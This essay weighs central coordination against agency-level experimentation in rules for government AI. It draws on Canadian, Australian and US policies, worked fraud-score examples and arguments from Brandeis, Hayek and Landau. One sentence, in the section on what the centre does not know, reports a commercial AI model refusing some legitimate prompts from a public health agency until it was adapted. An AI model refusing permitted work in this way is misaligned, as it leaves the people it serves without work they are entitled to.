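# Central Coordination or Agency-Level Experimentation in Public Sector AI Rules

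## Who sets the rules for AI inside government

Public sector AI rules are the requirements a government places on its own departments when they use artificial intelligence, for instance to screen job applicants, sort benefit claims or search records. AI regulation in the more familiar sense mostly covers companies and the products they sell. A government has to decide whether the centre or the agency should write its public sector rules. The centre is a body that can set rules for many agencies of one government, such as a budget office, a cabinet office or a digital agency. The agency is the department or public body that uses the AI to do its own work.

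Arguments over centralisation predate AI. The political scientist Daniel Schiff (2026) notes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that they recur in healthcare, education and IT, that preferences can swing back and forth, and that the arguments sometimes stand in for other political disputes. AI adds a difficulty because nobody can list its faults in advance and it keeps changing once it is in use. An arrangement for making rules therefore has to produce sensible rules at the start, reveal risks early and let somebody correct mistakes quickly.

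### The parts of a rule

A rule for public sector AI has six parts: which systems it covers, who classifies a system as risky, the minimum practices, who may grant waivers, what agencies must report, and who enforces the rule. Minimum practices are the safeguards every agency must apply to a risky system, such as testing, impact assessment and human review. A government can give each of the six parts to a different body, so "central" and "decentralised" are rough labels for what is usually a mixture.

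A central AI rule must first define which institutions and systems it covers. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its founding statute. Within the bound institutions, the directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting a client's rights or interests, including one that only produces a score for an officer to read before deciding. Appendix C of the Australian Government's policy on AI use lists criteria for coverage, including whether the AI will materially influence administrative decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), a central body, can also add a use by declaring it an elevated risk. The US equivalent, OMB's *Accelerating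 Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, excludes AI in national security systems.

An AI system's risk level determines how strict its rules are. In Canada, agency staff answer the questions that set this level, but the centre wrote the questions and the scoring formula. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels, with Level III starting just above 50%. An agency that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points (53%) would therefore be at Level III, but good answers on mitigation could lower its score to 76.5 points (45%) and place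 it at Level II. The 2023 text of the directive, which the Secretariat has since amended, requires a human to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II.

US agencies apply a definition instead of a formula. AI is high-impact, and must meet the minimum practices, only when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so coverage depends heavily on how agencies interpret "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources office, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries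 of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates is bound to influence who gets the job, and can now do so without the safeguards. In Canada, a tool that filters résumés for interviews is covered regardless of who makes the final choice. Much the same software would therefore be subject to safeguards in Canada but not in the US, even if the two countries' safeguards were identical.

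A waiver is an agency's recorded decision to skip a minimum practice for a given system. In the United States, the agency's chief AI officer can grant one and must report it to the budget office. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) traces this arrangement through the Biden and Trump administrations. A Canadian department must instead request a waiver. Two of its senior officials approve the request, which then goes to a central board, the Enterprise Architecture Review Board.

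Agencies report both to central bodies and to the public. Canadian departments publish their completed assessments online. Australian agencies keep a register of covered uses and share it with the DTA every six months, according to the APS Academy, which trains the country's public servants. Governments describe enforcement more vaguely than the rest of their rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reserves the right to take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board finds appropriate.

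### One fraud score under four arrangements

Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool from a private vendor to score every claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud. Officers investigate claims that score above 80, which delays payment for several weeks. Who makes each decision about the tool depends on how the government divides authority between a central body and the agency.

| Part of the rule | Full central control | Central minimum with agency discretion | Voluntary template | Full agency control |
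|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Centre declares that fraud scores are covered | Centre writes the test; agency applies it to the tool | Agency decides whether to use the template at all | Agency decides |
| Classification | Centre rates the tool | Agency rates it against the centre's definition | Agency rates it, with the centre's questionnaire to hand | Agency rates it on its own scale, or not at all |
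| Minimum practices | Centre prescribes the tests and perhaps the cut-off of 80 | Centre sets a floor; agency picks the tests and may add more | Centre suggests; agency takes what it finds useful | Agency writes its own |
| Waivers | Centre alone | Senior agency official, who tells the centre | None needed | Agency managers |
| Reporting | To the centre, on the centre's form | To the centre, at fixed intervals | Whatever the agency chooses to share | Whatever the agency chooses to share |
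| Enforcement | Centre can switch the tool off | Agency must stop a tool that falls short; centre can press it | Nobody outside the agency | Agency head |

General law on privacy, security and fair procedure applies in every column. Real governments match the columns only roughly. Canada leans towards central control because its centre considers requests for exceptions and, in the 2023 text, the Treasury Board itself approves Level IV systems. But departments still fill in the questionnaire. Australia and the United States set minimum requirements centrally. Bodies that the Canadian directive does not bind can adopt it voluntarily, and Crown corporations, for example, can do so by signing an agreement.

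Suppose the tool scores people with irregular earnings too high, and the investigating officers start to notice. Under full agency control, their manager can raise the cut-off the same week, but another agency with the same product may never hear of it. Under full central control, the manager must first persuade the centre, and the correction then reaches every agency at once. But if the centre chose the cut-off of 80, every agency that scores claims has been making the same mistake. This is a shared error, a fault that appears in many agencies at once because they follow the same rule or use the same system. With a central minimum, the manager can act alone, and the centre learns of the fault only if agencies have to report it. The voluntary template also lets the manager act alone. Its one advantage over full agency control is that agencies that adopt it record the same facts about the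 tool in the same form.

### Trying out tools and trying out rules

When a benefits agency runs a fraud score on last year's claims to see whether it finds fraud, it is experimenting with a tool. An experiment with rules would test the safeguards around the score. For example, officers in one office might have to write down a reason before stopping a payment, while officers in another need only confirm the tool's flag. The agency could then compare how many of the tool's errors each office catches and how much time each takes. An agency can run dozens of tool pilots without learning which safeguards work.

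In all three countries, permission to experiment mainly covers trying out tools. Australia exempts early-stage experiments that don't commit the agency to anything, don't risk harming anyone and add no privacy or security risk. Canada exempts research on sample data but covers any pilot whose outputs feed into decisions about real clients. According to Langevin, US agencies may run pilots without following the full set of practices if the pilots are small and short, the chief AI officer approves and tracks them, participants can opt in or out where possible, and the agency still applies the practices where it can. A three-month trial of the fraud score on 500 live claims would therefore be subject to the full rule in Canada but could be exempt from much of the US one.

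An exemption of this kind temporarily relaxes safeguards but does not test one safeguard against another. Australia comes a little closer to doing so. The Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* permits an agency to replace the central assessment tool with its own process, so two agencies may assess similar systems differently. But the agency's process must include everything in the central tool and produce the same or a higher risk rating. Agencies can therefore learn whether a stricter assessment catches more problems, but not whether a lighter one would catch as many.

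### What makes a trial informative

A trial of either sort is useful to others when someone states the question beforehand, there is something to compare the result with, someone records the result even if it is bad, and others can use it.

The comparison is the easiest of these to leave out. Say officers investigate 1,000 claims that scored above 80 and find fraud in 150. That figure means little until they also investigate 1,000 claims picked at random. If they find 140 frauds in the random group, the tool is barely better than random selection; if they find 30, it is five times better. Random checks cost money and delay honest claimants, so an agency will be tempted to skip them, but a few agencies do include them. In a published assessment of a machine-learning model that ranks employment insurance cases for officers, the Government of Canada lists randomised manual spot checks among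 the safeguards. These could supply the comparison if officers keep the results. A trial of a rule also needs a comparison, but with a different measure, such as the number of payments wrongly stopped under each version of the safeguard. Stating the question first matters because a team that looks at ten measures afterwards is likely to find one that improved by chance.

Agencies also fail to record and share what they learn. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of government. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. The General Services Administration already ran an online repository for sharing such lessons, but officials said they were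 not prepared to contribute because their agencies' policies did not require them to collect any. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. GAO chose them partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so there is little reason to expect better habits elsewhere.

### Rules for a technology that changes

One of the two problems called technological uncertainty is that nobody knows all the ways a system will fail when officials write the rule or when the agency installs the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat warns that risks are difficult to anticipate fully while a system is in development. Departments must therefore complete the assessment at the start of design and again before launch, and review it afterwards. Staff who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious on the mitigation questions, because the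 agency gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot vouch for, but on the risk questions it lowers the risk level. A benefits agency that does not know how its vendor's model treats irregular earnings would get a lower risk score than one that has found out. The second assessment should correct this if somebody has learned the answer by then.

The other problem is that a system can change after the agency has assessed it. The vendor may retrain or replace the model, and the agency may begin to use the score for something new. In Australia, agencies must review their assessment when the scope, use or operation of a system changes materially. For vendor changes, the Australian Government says only that agencies "should" monitor for them and could ask for notice in the contract. That is a weak provision for the fraud score, because a vendor's update can move thousands of claimants above or below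 80 without any action by the agency.

Whole rules go out of date as well. Schiff's chapter describes a "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than policymakers can agree, write and test their rules. European Union officials had worked on AI for years when generative AI became popular in late 2022, and it largely took them by surprise. Governments respond by promising to revise their rules. Canada's 2023 text provides for a review every two years. The Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025, some fifteen months after the version it replaced, and commits to evolving with the technology. A timetable for revision is useful, but how much officials know when they reopen a rule depends on whether agencies have run informative trials and reported their faults in the meantime.

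### Why agencies are not small states

Much of the research on whether governments learn from each other's experiments concerns policy diffusion, in which one government's policy choice affects the choices of others. This research is mostly about states, cities and countries, and only part of it applies to agencies.

Unlike US states, agencies within a government share a chief executive. A president or prime minister can order every department to adopt what worked in one, and could order two departments to try different safeguards, whereas a governor cannot direct another state. The same person also sets priorities for all of them. A push for rapid adoption reaches every agency at the same time, so their choices are less independent than those of fifty separately elected governors. Agencies also have no voters of their own. A governor who keeps a bad fraud-scoring system may lose votes at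 the next election, and residents can see whether the next state does better. A claimant has only one benefits agency, and the pressure on its managers comes from ministers, legislators, auditors, courts and the press, and may come late.

Lessons about AI may transfer less easily between agencies than between states, because agencies' work differs more. Two neighbouring states both pay unemployment benefits and license drivers, so what one learns about fraud scores concerns nearly the same task in the other. Within one government, a benefits agency may sit alongside a weather service and a border force, which do very different work. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared thirty uses of AI in American government and found that federal bodies mostly use it for control, such as surveillance and enforcement, while cities mostly use it to improve services and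 states do some of both. The study compares levels of government, not agencies, and its cases were picked to reveal patterns rather than to represent all uses, so it cannot measure how well lessons apply elsewhere. It does give a reason to doubt that a city's experience with a service chatbot would help much with a federal fraud score.

Differences in mission justify less than agencies sometimes claim, though. Langevin accepts that clinical tools and benefits tools cause different harms and that agencies need room to judge their own risks, but argues that this is no reason for each to invent its own procedure for managing them. Separating risks from procedures helps agencies decide what they can learn from one another. The tolerable error rate for a fraud score is of little use to a hospital, but a hospital's rule on whether waivers lapse unless renewed might serve a benefits agency quite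 well. Even then, the borrowing agency needs staff to act on the rule. Some US chief AI officers have a team with technical expertise, while others hold the post on top of unrelated duties, and a safeguard that works for the first group may not be carried out by the second.

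## The case for rules set at the centre

Few supporters of central rules want the centre to run every system. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister behind the UK's digital reforms of 2010 to 2015, gives the fullest statement of their position. His *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls* (2021) proposed a small central team of experts for each kind of work that all departments share, such as IT or procurement. Each team would set common standards, impose sanctions on departments that ignored them, and step in to "prevent departments from going down the wrong path before the damage is done". Departments would still deliver most services. Maude was writing about spending and IT in general, but analysts in the United States have since applied similar reasoning to AI.

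### The same protection from every agency

Someone who claims a disability benefit from one agency and housing aid from another has the same interest in a correct decision from both. If each agency writes its own rules, one may test its scoring tool, tell applicants about it and let them appeal, while the other does none of this. Supporters of central rules object that the person is then treated differently only because of how the government happens to divide its work.

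Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, adds that well-funded agencies can build good safeguards, but smaller ones, including some whose tools affect poor people most, may not be able to. GovInsider's *Why digital government must come from the centre* argues that weak centres lead to "two-speed bureaucracies", where drivers easily get a digital licence while disabled people fill in long paper forms. It also argues that voters judge a government by its least competent part.

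A common rule protects people equally only if agencies cannot easily exempt themselves from it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considered the 2024 US rules mostly strong but complained that agencies had "far too much discretion to opt out" of key safeguards.

A common rule does not guarantee a high level of protection either. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the 2024 rules, to which Friedler contributed in the Biden White House, with the Trump administration's 2025 replacement. For every agency at once, the replacement dropped the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out. It kept the minimum practices and the public inventories of AI systems, which a coalition of over a dozen organisations had asked OMB to keep a month earlier, according to the privacy group EPIC (2025).

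### Different risks, common procedure

Langevin's distinction between risks and the procedures for managing them leaves room for some reasonable differences between agencies. Only people who know the benefit can assess the risk that a fraud score will treat certain groups unfairly. A common rule can settle procedural questions, such as when testing happens and whether the reviewer is independent of the team that built the tool.

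Langevin presents evidence that agencies' procedures differ for reasons unrelated to their work. For example, the Department of Homeland Security re-evaluates its waivers every year, while a small justice agency that supervises offenders was still writing its waiver procedure. Supervising offenders does not make a waiver procedure less necessary. The difference reflects staff and money, and Langevin concludes that "this is where inconsistency becomes a governance problem".

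The line between risk and procedure is harder to draw in some cases. A right to opt out is a procedure, and it makes sense for a fraud score. But Stanford RegLab (2023), a university group that helps agencies use data, pointed out to OMB that the US Postal Service has used machines to read digits since 1965 and cannot let people opt out each time they send a letter. A common procedure therefore has to vary with the level of risk. If the centre defines those levels, it also decides who gets protection at all, which is a question of substance. Langevin's distinction still rules out many needless differences, but it does not limit the centre to neutral procedural rules.

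### Too few experts to go round

Evaluating an AI system takes people who understand machine learning, and others who know procurement, privacy law and the agency's own work. An agency needs most of these skills whether it runs two risky systems or two hundred, so the cost per system is highest in the smallest agencies. If a competent team had five people, forty small agencies would need 200, about as many experts as the Biden administration's hiring drive brought into the whole federal government. Many of those hires may have since left. Langevin reports that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025 and that cuts removed entire digital teams.

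The early leaders of the Government Digital Service (GDS), the UK's central digital agency, had a remedy for this, a pool of specialists called "the bench" from which any department could borrow. Jerry Fishenden, James Duncan and James Findlay, who helped to set up GDS's first programmes, describe it in Computer Weekly's *Fixing government digital transformation*. Maude gives a further reason to connect experts to the centre. A specialist who reports only to the head of a department may have to compromise on professional judgement because the department's leaders want the project to go ahead. A second line of reporting, to a senior expert at the centre, makes it easier to say no. An AI evaluator whose agency has already announced a launch would face the same pressure.

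This argument supports central experts more strongly than it supports central rules. The US Small Business Administration had been under common federal AI rules for more than two years when its inspector general found that it still needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A shared pool of evaluators could equally serve agencies that write their own rules. The centre may also be short of experts. Friedler and Selbst doubt that OMB has many staff with deep AI expertise, and think its one technical office could not oversee the more than 2,000 uses that agencies reported in 2024.

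### Seeing what departments are doing

The GDS leaders defended central controls mainly as a source of information. The controls required departments to submit their digital and IT plans to the centre. Savings mattered, and the Treasury's backing gave GDS authority, but Fishenden, Duncan and Findlay say they chiefly needed "a single view across government", because the centre had little idea which contracts, systems and staff departments had. Departments did not use the same accounting categories, and GDS had to get some of the data from their suppliers and industry analysts.

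AI adds another problem, because agencies can define the same error measure differently. Suppose a benefits agency scores 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and its tool flags 500 claims, 100 of them fraudulent and 400 honest. One official might report an error rate of 80%, the share of flagged claims that were honest. Another might report about 4%, the share of honest claims that the tool flagged. Both figures are correct, and people call both a "false positive rate". If two agencies had tools that performed identically but reported different rates, a reader would think one tool was twenty times worse than the other.

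The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) therefore asked OMB for submission standards, quality checks and a single central inventory. The center's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use of AI* (2024) recommends that each entry cover the system's inputs, outputs and purpose, and how the agency measures its success.

Of the arguments for central rules, the need for common definitions is the hardest to rebut, because a definition is useful for comparison only if most agencies adopt it, and the UK departments had not agreed on one without prompting. But the argument justifies less central control than its supporters sometimes suggest. Agencies could apply quite different safeguards and still report the results in the same terms, as they would have to for anyone to learn from the differences.

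### One large customer

A government that buys as one customer can demand more from suppliers than a single agency can. Maude complained that the UK's purchasing body lost the savings from buying in volume by offering departments 23 suppliers of passenger vehicles. Mike Bracken, the first head of GDS, said as he left the job in 2015 that government had hundreds of separate contracts with payment providers. He added in the same interview, Computer Weekly's *Government digital chief Mike Bracken*, that no department had ever built a platform that worked for all the others.

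The US government has bought AI this way. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that agencies in all three branches of government could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for $1 per agency for up to a year. But the price is weak evidence of buying power. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), the big AI companies offered cheap access in the hope of wide uptake, and a company that wants to become indispensable will give discounts without much pressure.

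Contract terms matter more for safety than the price. A single benefits agency is unlikely to get a large vendor to promise notice before changing a model, but a buyer for the whole government might. A powerful buyer can also push for weaker safeguards, so buying power improves them only if the buyer wants them. From late 2025 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use. The company gave up most of them but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

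### Recalling a system everywhere

If a product turns out to be dangerous, a central body can order every agency to remove it. Australia did this with products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. On 4 February 2025, the secretary of the Department of Home Affairs directed government entities to block DeepSeek's products and remove any they found, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* reports that the order applied from the next day and covered non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which leaves out government bodies that are separate corporations.

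After a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to identify what depended on the model and look for alternatives. Voluntary rules would probably not have produced such a fast response across agencies.

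Both cases show how quickly a central body can remove a product once it has decided to. Australia acted on a security assessment, and the US order followed a quarrel over contract terms. Neither case began with an agency discovering that a system was making bad decisions about people, so they are little evidence of how soon a central body would learn that a fraud score was failing, and a recall could not start before someone knew.

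### When the centre is wrong

When a central rule is mistaken, every agency bound by it repeats the mistake, and the Anthropic order gives critics of central power a strong example. In August 2026 the District Court called the measures against the company "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism. Civilian agencies had dropped Anthropic's product on the President's instruction, without finding it faulty themselves. They could use it again only after the court's preliminary injunction of 26 March, when GSA (2026) announced that it was restoring access. The courts have not agreed on the whole dispute, however, and in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

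Less dramatic errors may last longer. If the Office of Personnel Management has misjudged how much AI rankings influence hiring officials, every agency that follows its August 2026 advice will leave applicants without the safeguards, and a court may never review the mistake.

Supporters of central rules reply that separate rules do not guarantee separate errors, since agencies that choose independently may still buy the same tool from the same vendor. They also doubt that departments left alone make fewer mistakes. Maude says that UK departments assessed their own major projects before 2010, and that a new central authority turned a 70% failure rate into a 70% success rate within two years. He was the minister responsible and does not explain how success was measured, so the figure needs checking.

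### What the centre does not know

US agencies use AI to spot invasive bullfrogs and to identify veterans at risk of suicide. Officials in a budget office are unlikely to know how much harm a missed case does in either. Uniform settings can also get in the way of an unusual mission. In 2025, a general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to adapt the model's use to the agency's work.

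The centre knows less than departments about their fields, but Maude argues that departments' interests can bias what they tell it. Technical advice that reaches the centre through a department may lean towards what its leaders already prefer, and departments tend to claim that their needs are unique when, in most cases, they are not. Friedler and Selbst give the centre's lack of knowledge as one reason why OMB mostly prescribes how agencies should manage risk and leaves judgements about the systems themselves to people who know the field. Bracken, though frustrated with departments, also wanted "a mixed model".

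### When rules become forms

If agencies make those judgements, a central office without specialist knowledge can check whether they have filled in a box, but has trouble checking whether the answer is true. Friedler and Selbst found that the US Justice Department had entered "None" under key risks for every system in use that it had to assess. The centre therefore learned nothing from the form, even though it was uniform.

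Stanford RegLab objected that uniform safeguards would also delay useful tools. In a response co-written by a founder of the US government's digital service, the lab supported most of OMB's draft but feared that rules meant for risky systems would hold up low-risk ones, such as software that digitises documents. Delay can also harm people. Human decisions on eligibility for food assistance contain errors 44% of the time, the lab noted, so an imperfect tool might still be an improvement.

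Defenders of central controls say that forms are only part of the work. In *Understanding why Spending Controls are more than just about box ticking*, Roger Bearpark (2015), a GDS adviser, described working with the Home Office on its cases for nearly two years. This is a convincing reply to complaints about paperwork where the centre has enough advisers, but expertise is scarce. The OMB rules of 2025 address the burden by asking for safeguards in proportion to the expected risk. Agencies may not do the required work, however. A 2023 study cited by Langevin could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that central AI policies had required.

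### What evidence could settle

Most of these claims are empirical, and records from agencies could count against either side.

| Claim | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common procedures equalise protection | Waivers, appeals and wrongful decisions across agencies under one rule | Protection varies as much as it did without the rule |
| Central experts improve evaluation | Faults that small agencies catch with and without central help | Help makes no difference |
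| One buyer gets safer terms | Notice of model changes and access for testing, in central and separate contracts | Separate contracts are as good |
| The centre recalls faulty systems faster | Time from the first report of a fault to removal by the last agency | Agencies acting alone are as quick |
| Central rules spread mistakes | Number of agencies affected and time to correction | Agencies that choose separately share as many faults |
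| Uniform rules become form-filling | Share of assessments that change or stop a system | Many do |
| The centre misjudges agencies' missions | How often a central rule makes an agency's results worse | Rarely |

Two disagreements would remain even with perfect records. The first is about equal treatment. Someone who thinks it matters in itself may want one rule even if the best agencies would have done better without it. The second is about power. Fishenden, Duncan and Findlay, who wanted stronger central controls, quoted a warning that shared platforms could upset the balance between departments and create "a single point of oversight, power and control". That warning would still apply even if a centre made excellent decisions about AI for years.

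## The case for letting agencies write and test their own rules

Supporters of agency rules doubt that anyone yet knows which safeguards work. Until someone does, they argue, a government will learn faster if its agencies try different safeguards, keep the ones that work and drop the rest. Having forty agencies each write their own safeguards would waste effort if the centre already knew how to make a fraud score safe. The argument is much older than AI. Its best-known image comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932), which described a state as a laboratory for social and economic experiments.

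### States as laboratories

Oklahoma once required ice companies to hold a licence, which the state granted only where the existing supply was inadequate. Ernest Liebmann, who had no licence, challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court sided with him in 1932, according to Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent, which said that a single courageous state may, "if its citizens choose", act as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies without endangering the other states.

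Brandeis argued that a failed experiment would hurt only the state that tried it. His word "laboratory" also suggests that other states will learn from the result, but for that, separate rules aren't enough, and somebody has to measure what happened and publish it.

When agencies write their own rules, the harm from a bad rule is partly contained. If a benefits agency lets officers stop payments based on a score alone, the hospital service and the tax office are unaffected. But separate rules cannot contain a fault in a model that all three have bought. Brandeis's condition that a state's citizens choose the experiment also fits agencies badly, because they have no voters of their own.

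### What the people doing the work know

A second argument comes from the debate over planned economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) described the dispute as being about whether one authority or many individuals should plan the economy. He favoured the individuals because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A central authority works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter for the decision. Circumstances also keep changing, so Hayek treated rapid adaptation as the main economic problem and wanted to leave the final decisions to people who are familiar with the circumstances.

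An overall error rate can hide a problem that local staff can see. Suppose a fraud-scoring tool wrongly flags 400 of 10,000 honest claims, or 4%. Seasonal farm workers made 500 of the 10,000 claims, and the tool flags 150 of those, or 30%. The rate for everyone else is below 3%. The central office receives only the 4% figure, but an officer in a farming district sees honest farm workers investigated every autumn and understands the cause.

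Local staff can miss rare faults, however. If a fault wrongly stops one payment in every 1,000, an agency that makes 500 payment decisions a year has about a 61% chance of seeing no cases in the first year. Forty such agencies would together see about twenty cases, but they would have to pool their records to notice a pattern.

Hayek recognised that the person on the spot also needs information from elsewhere, and thought that prices supply it in a market. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. Hayek's reasoning supports letting agencies decide, but agencies have no equivalent of prices. If one agency discovers that its vendor's model mishandles irregular earnings, nothing automatically warns the next agency that buys the model.

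### Overlap as a way to find mistakes

In his 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau disputed the view, usual among administrative reformers, that it is wasteful for two agencies to do similar work. The paper opens with an airliner whose pilot landed safely despite a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft. Landau credits the reliability of airliners to this redundancy. Years later, in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, Landau and Chisholm called efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine" ever laid on public administration.

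If independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, two will both fail 1% of the time and three will all fail 0.1% of the time. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), which applies Landau's paper to weapons buying, quotes his point that redundancy has to grow only arithmetically for reliability to grow geometrically.

Landau also saw overlap as a way to detect errors. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he recommends following several competing strategies at once but separately. He reasoned that carrying out a plan is already an experiment, and that without "controls" nobody can tell which course of action is best. An organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. In Acquisition Talk's example, the Pentagon paid an average of more than $400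 million per rocket launch, and could see that this was too much only after SpaceX offered one for under $100 million.

Most agencies do not overlap in this way, since a country rarely has two benefits agencies. But they do buy the same products, and they may test them differently if they write their own rules. Suppose four agencies use one vendor's model, and each has its own test with an independent 40% chance of exposing a particular fault. The chance that at least one finds it is 87%. If all four must use the same central test and it misses the fault, all four miss it. This is probably the best argument for diversity in AI rules, because it concerns faults that nobody has thought of yet.

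The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the agency that finds the fault tells the others. If all four agencies rely on the vendor's test results, the model has in effect been tested only once. Overlap also does not require decentralisation. A reader of Acquisition Talk pointed out that the Pentagon's central planning system had paid for the nuclear triad, a very expensive form of redundancy. A central body that accepted Landau's argument could order agencies to test the same model in different ways.

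### When many searchers beat one

*Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) uses mathematical and computer models to examine when it helps to have many units looking for a good policy. In the models, a central government and several subunits search for solutions to policy problems of varying difficulty. The centre can search alone, or the subunits can search and keep their discoveries to themselves. In a third arrangement, the "policy laboratory", the subunits search in parallel and the centre then has them adopt the best solution found or move towards it. The subunits benefit from making several attempts at once and from combining partial solutions, while the centre searches more competently when a problem is hard.

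Kollman and colleagues found that the benefits of parallel search first rise and then fall as problems become harder. Very easy and very difficult problems may be best left to the centre, while parallel search by agencies works best on those in between. A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose ten agencies each make one independent attempt to find a good safeguard, and any agency can recognise success. Using ten agencies instead of one adds little if a single attempt would almost certainly succeed or if all ten would almost certainly fail, so the benefit is greatest between those extremes.

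| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds | Gain from the other nine attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy) | Almost 100% | 10 points |
| 20% (moderate) | 89% | 69 points |
| 1% (very hard) | 10% | 9 points |

Ten agencies add little over one on the easy problem, because the first attempt usually succeeds. On the very hard problem, nearly all ten attempts fail. If the centre's better experts had a 15% chance of solving that problem, they would be more likely to solve it than all ten agencies combined. On the moderate problem, the centre would need an 89% chance of success to match the agencies.

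Some parts of an AI rule look easy in this sense, such as deciding that an agency should name a person responsible for each system. Getting officers to question a score instead of approving it automatically may be moderately hard, and agencies could plausibly find different ways to do it. Detecting a subtle new fault in a vendor's latest model may be very hard for an agency with no specialists. These ratings are judgements, because the simulation cannot show how hard each problem is.

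The models also offer little support for letting agencies work alone. In the arrangement that did well, a centre spreads the best solution, which supports agency trials more than permanent agency rules. Searchers also need to recognise a better solution when they find one. In the earlier example, an agency that checked only high-scoring claims could not tell whether its tool beat random selection, and it would have the same trouble judging its safeguards.

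### Harms that appear only in use

The AI version of the argument is prominent at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours light regulation. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a policy brief for state and local leaders, Dean Ball (2024) compares AI with electricity. When Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879, nobody could have guessed that electric motors would lead to the assembly line. Ball thinks that AI's dangers are equally hard to foresee and that laboratory testing cannot certify a model as free of risk. He writes that "risks must be observed before they can be mitigated", and he thinks society observes them through widespread use.

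On this view, early uniform rules are a problem because the officials who write them can guard only against failures they can imagine at the time. Once a rule is in force, agencies spend their time on the listed safeguards and have less reason to look for other failures. Because all agencies follow the same rule, nobody can see whether a different safeguard would have worked better.

Ball therefore wants agencies to be free to experiment without time-consuming impact assessments, and does not want chief AI officers to become "soft regulators" inside their agencies. He would begin with routine paperwork and internal tools, where mistakes do less harm, and have staff apply what they learn when considering riskier systems that deal with the public. The Mercatus Center's *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, a comment on OMB's 2023 draft rules, argues that rules can also do harm by making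 an agency keep using an older, worse method. For example, an agency that insists on human translators cannot offer real-time translation to many people.

The comment also proposes two ways to learn from use. Staff who write code and contracts would have a channel for telling senior officials which rules get in their way. Agencies would also measure how deeply staff use each system, because an inventory does not show whether a tool goes unused or staff rely on it too much. Over-reliance is one harm that tests before launch would not reveal.

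These arguments show that officials need experience of AI in use, but not that each agency needs its own rules, since a central body could allow widespread use under one light rule and revise it. Ball himself recommends clear standards for government use of AI and a statewide board, chaired by the governor or an officer who reports to the governor, to share good practice and common pitfalls. Central rules can also change. OMB replaced its 2024 rules in about a year, though the replacement followed a presidential election, and agencies had had little time to produce evidence for or against the safeguards that the new rules dropped.

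Using a tool does not reveal its harms unless somebody looks for them. An agency may see that a tool saves time long before it sees that payments have been wrongly stopped, because its own staff notice the time saved, while the stopped payments mostly affect people outside the agency. Starting with paperwork limits the damage, but the agency learns more about drafting errors than about what happens to claimants when a score is wrong.

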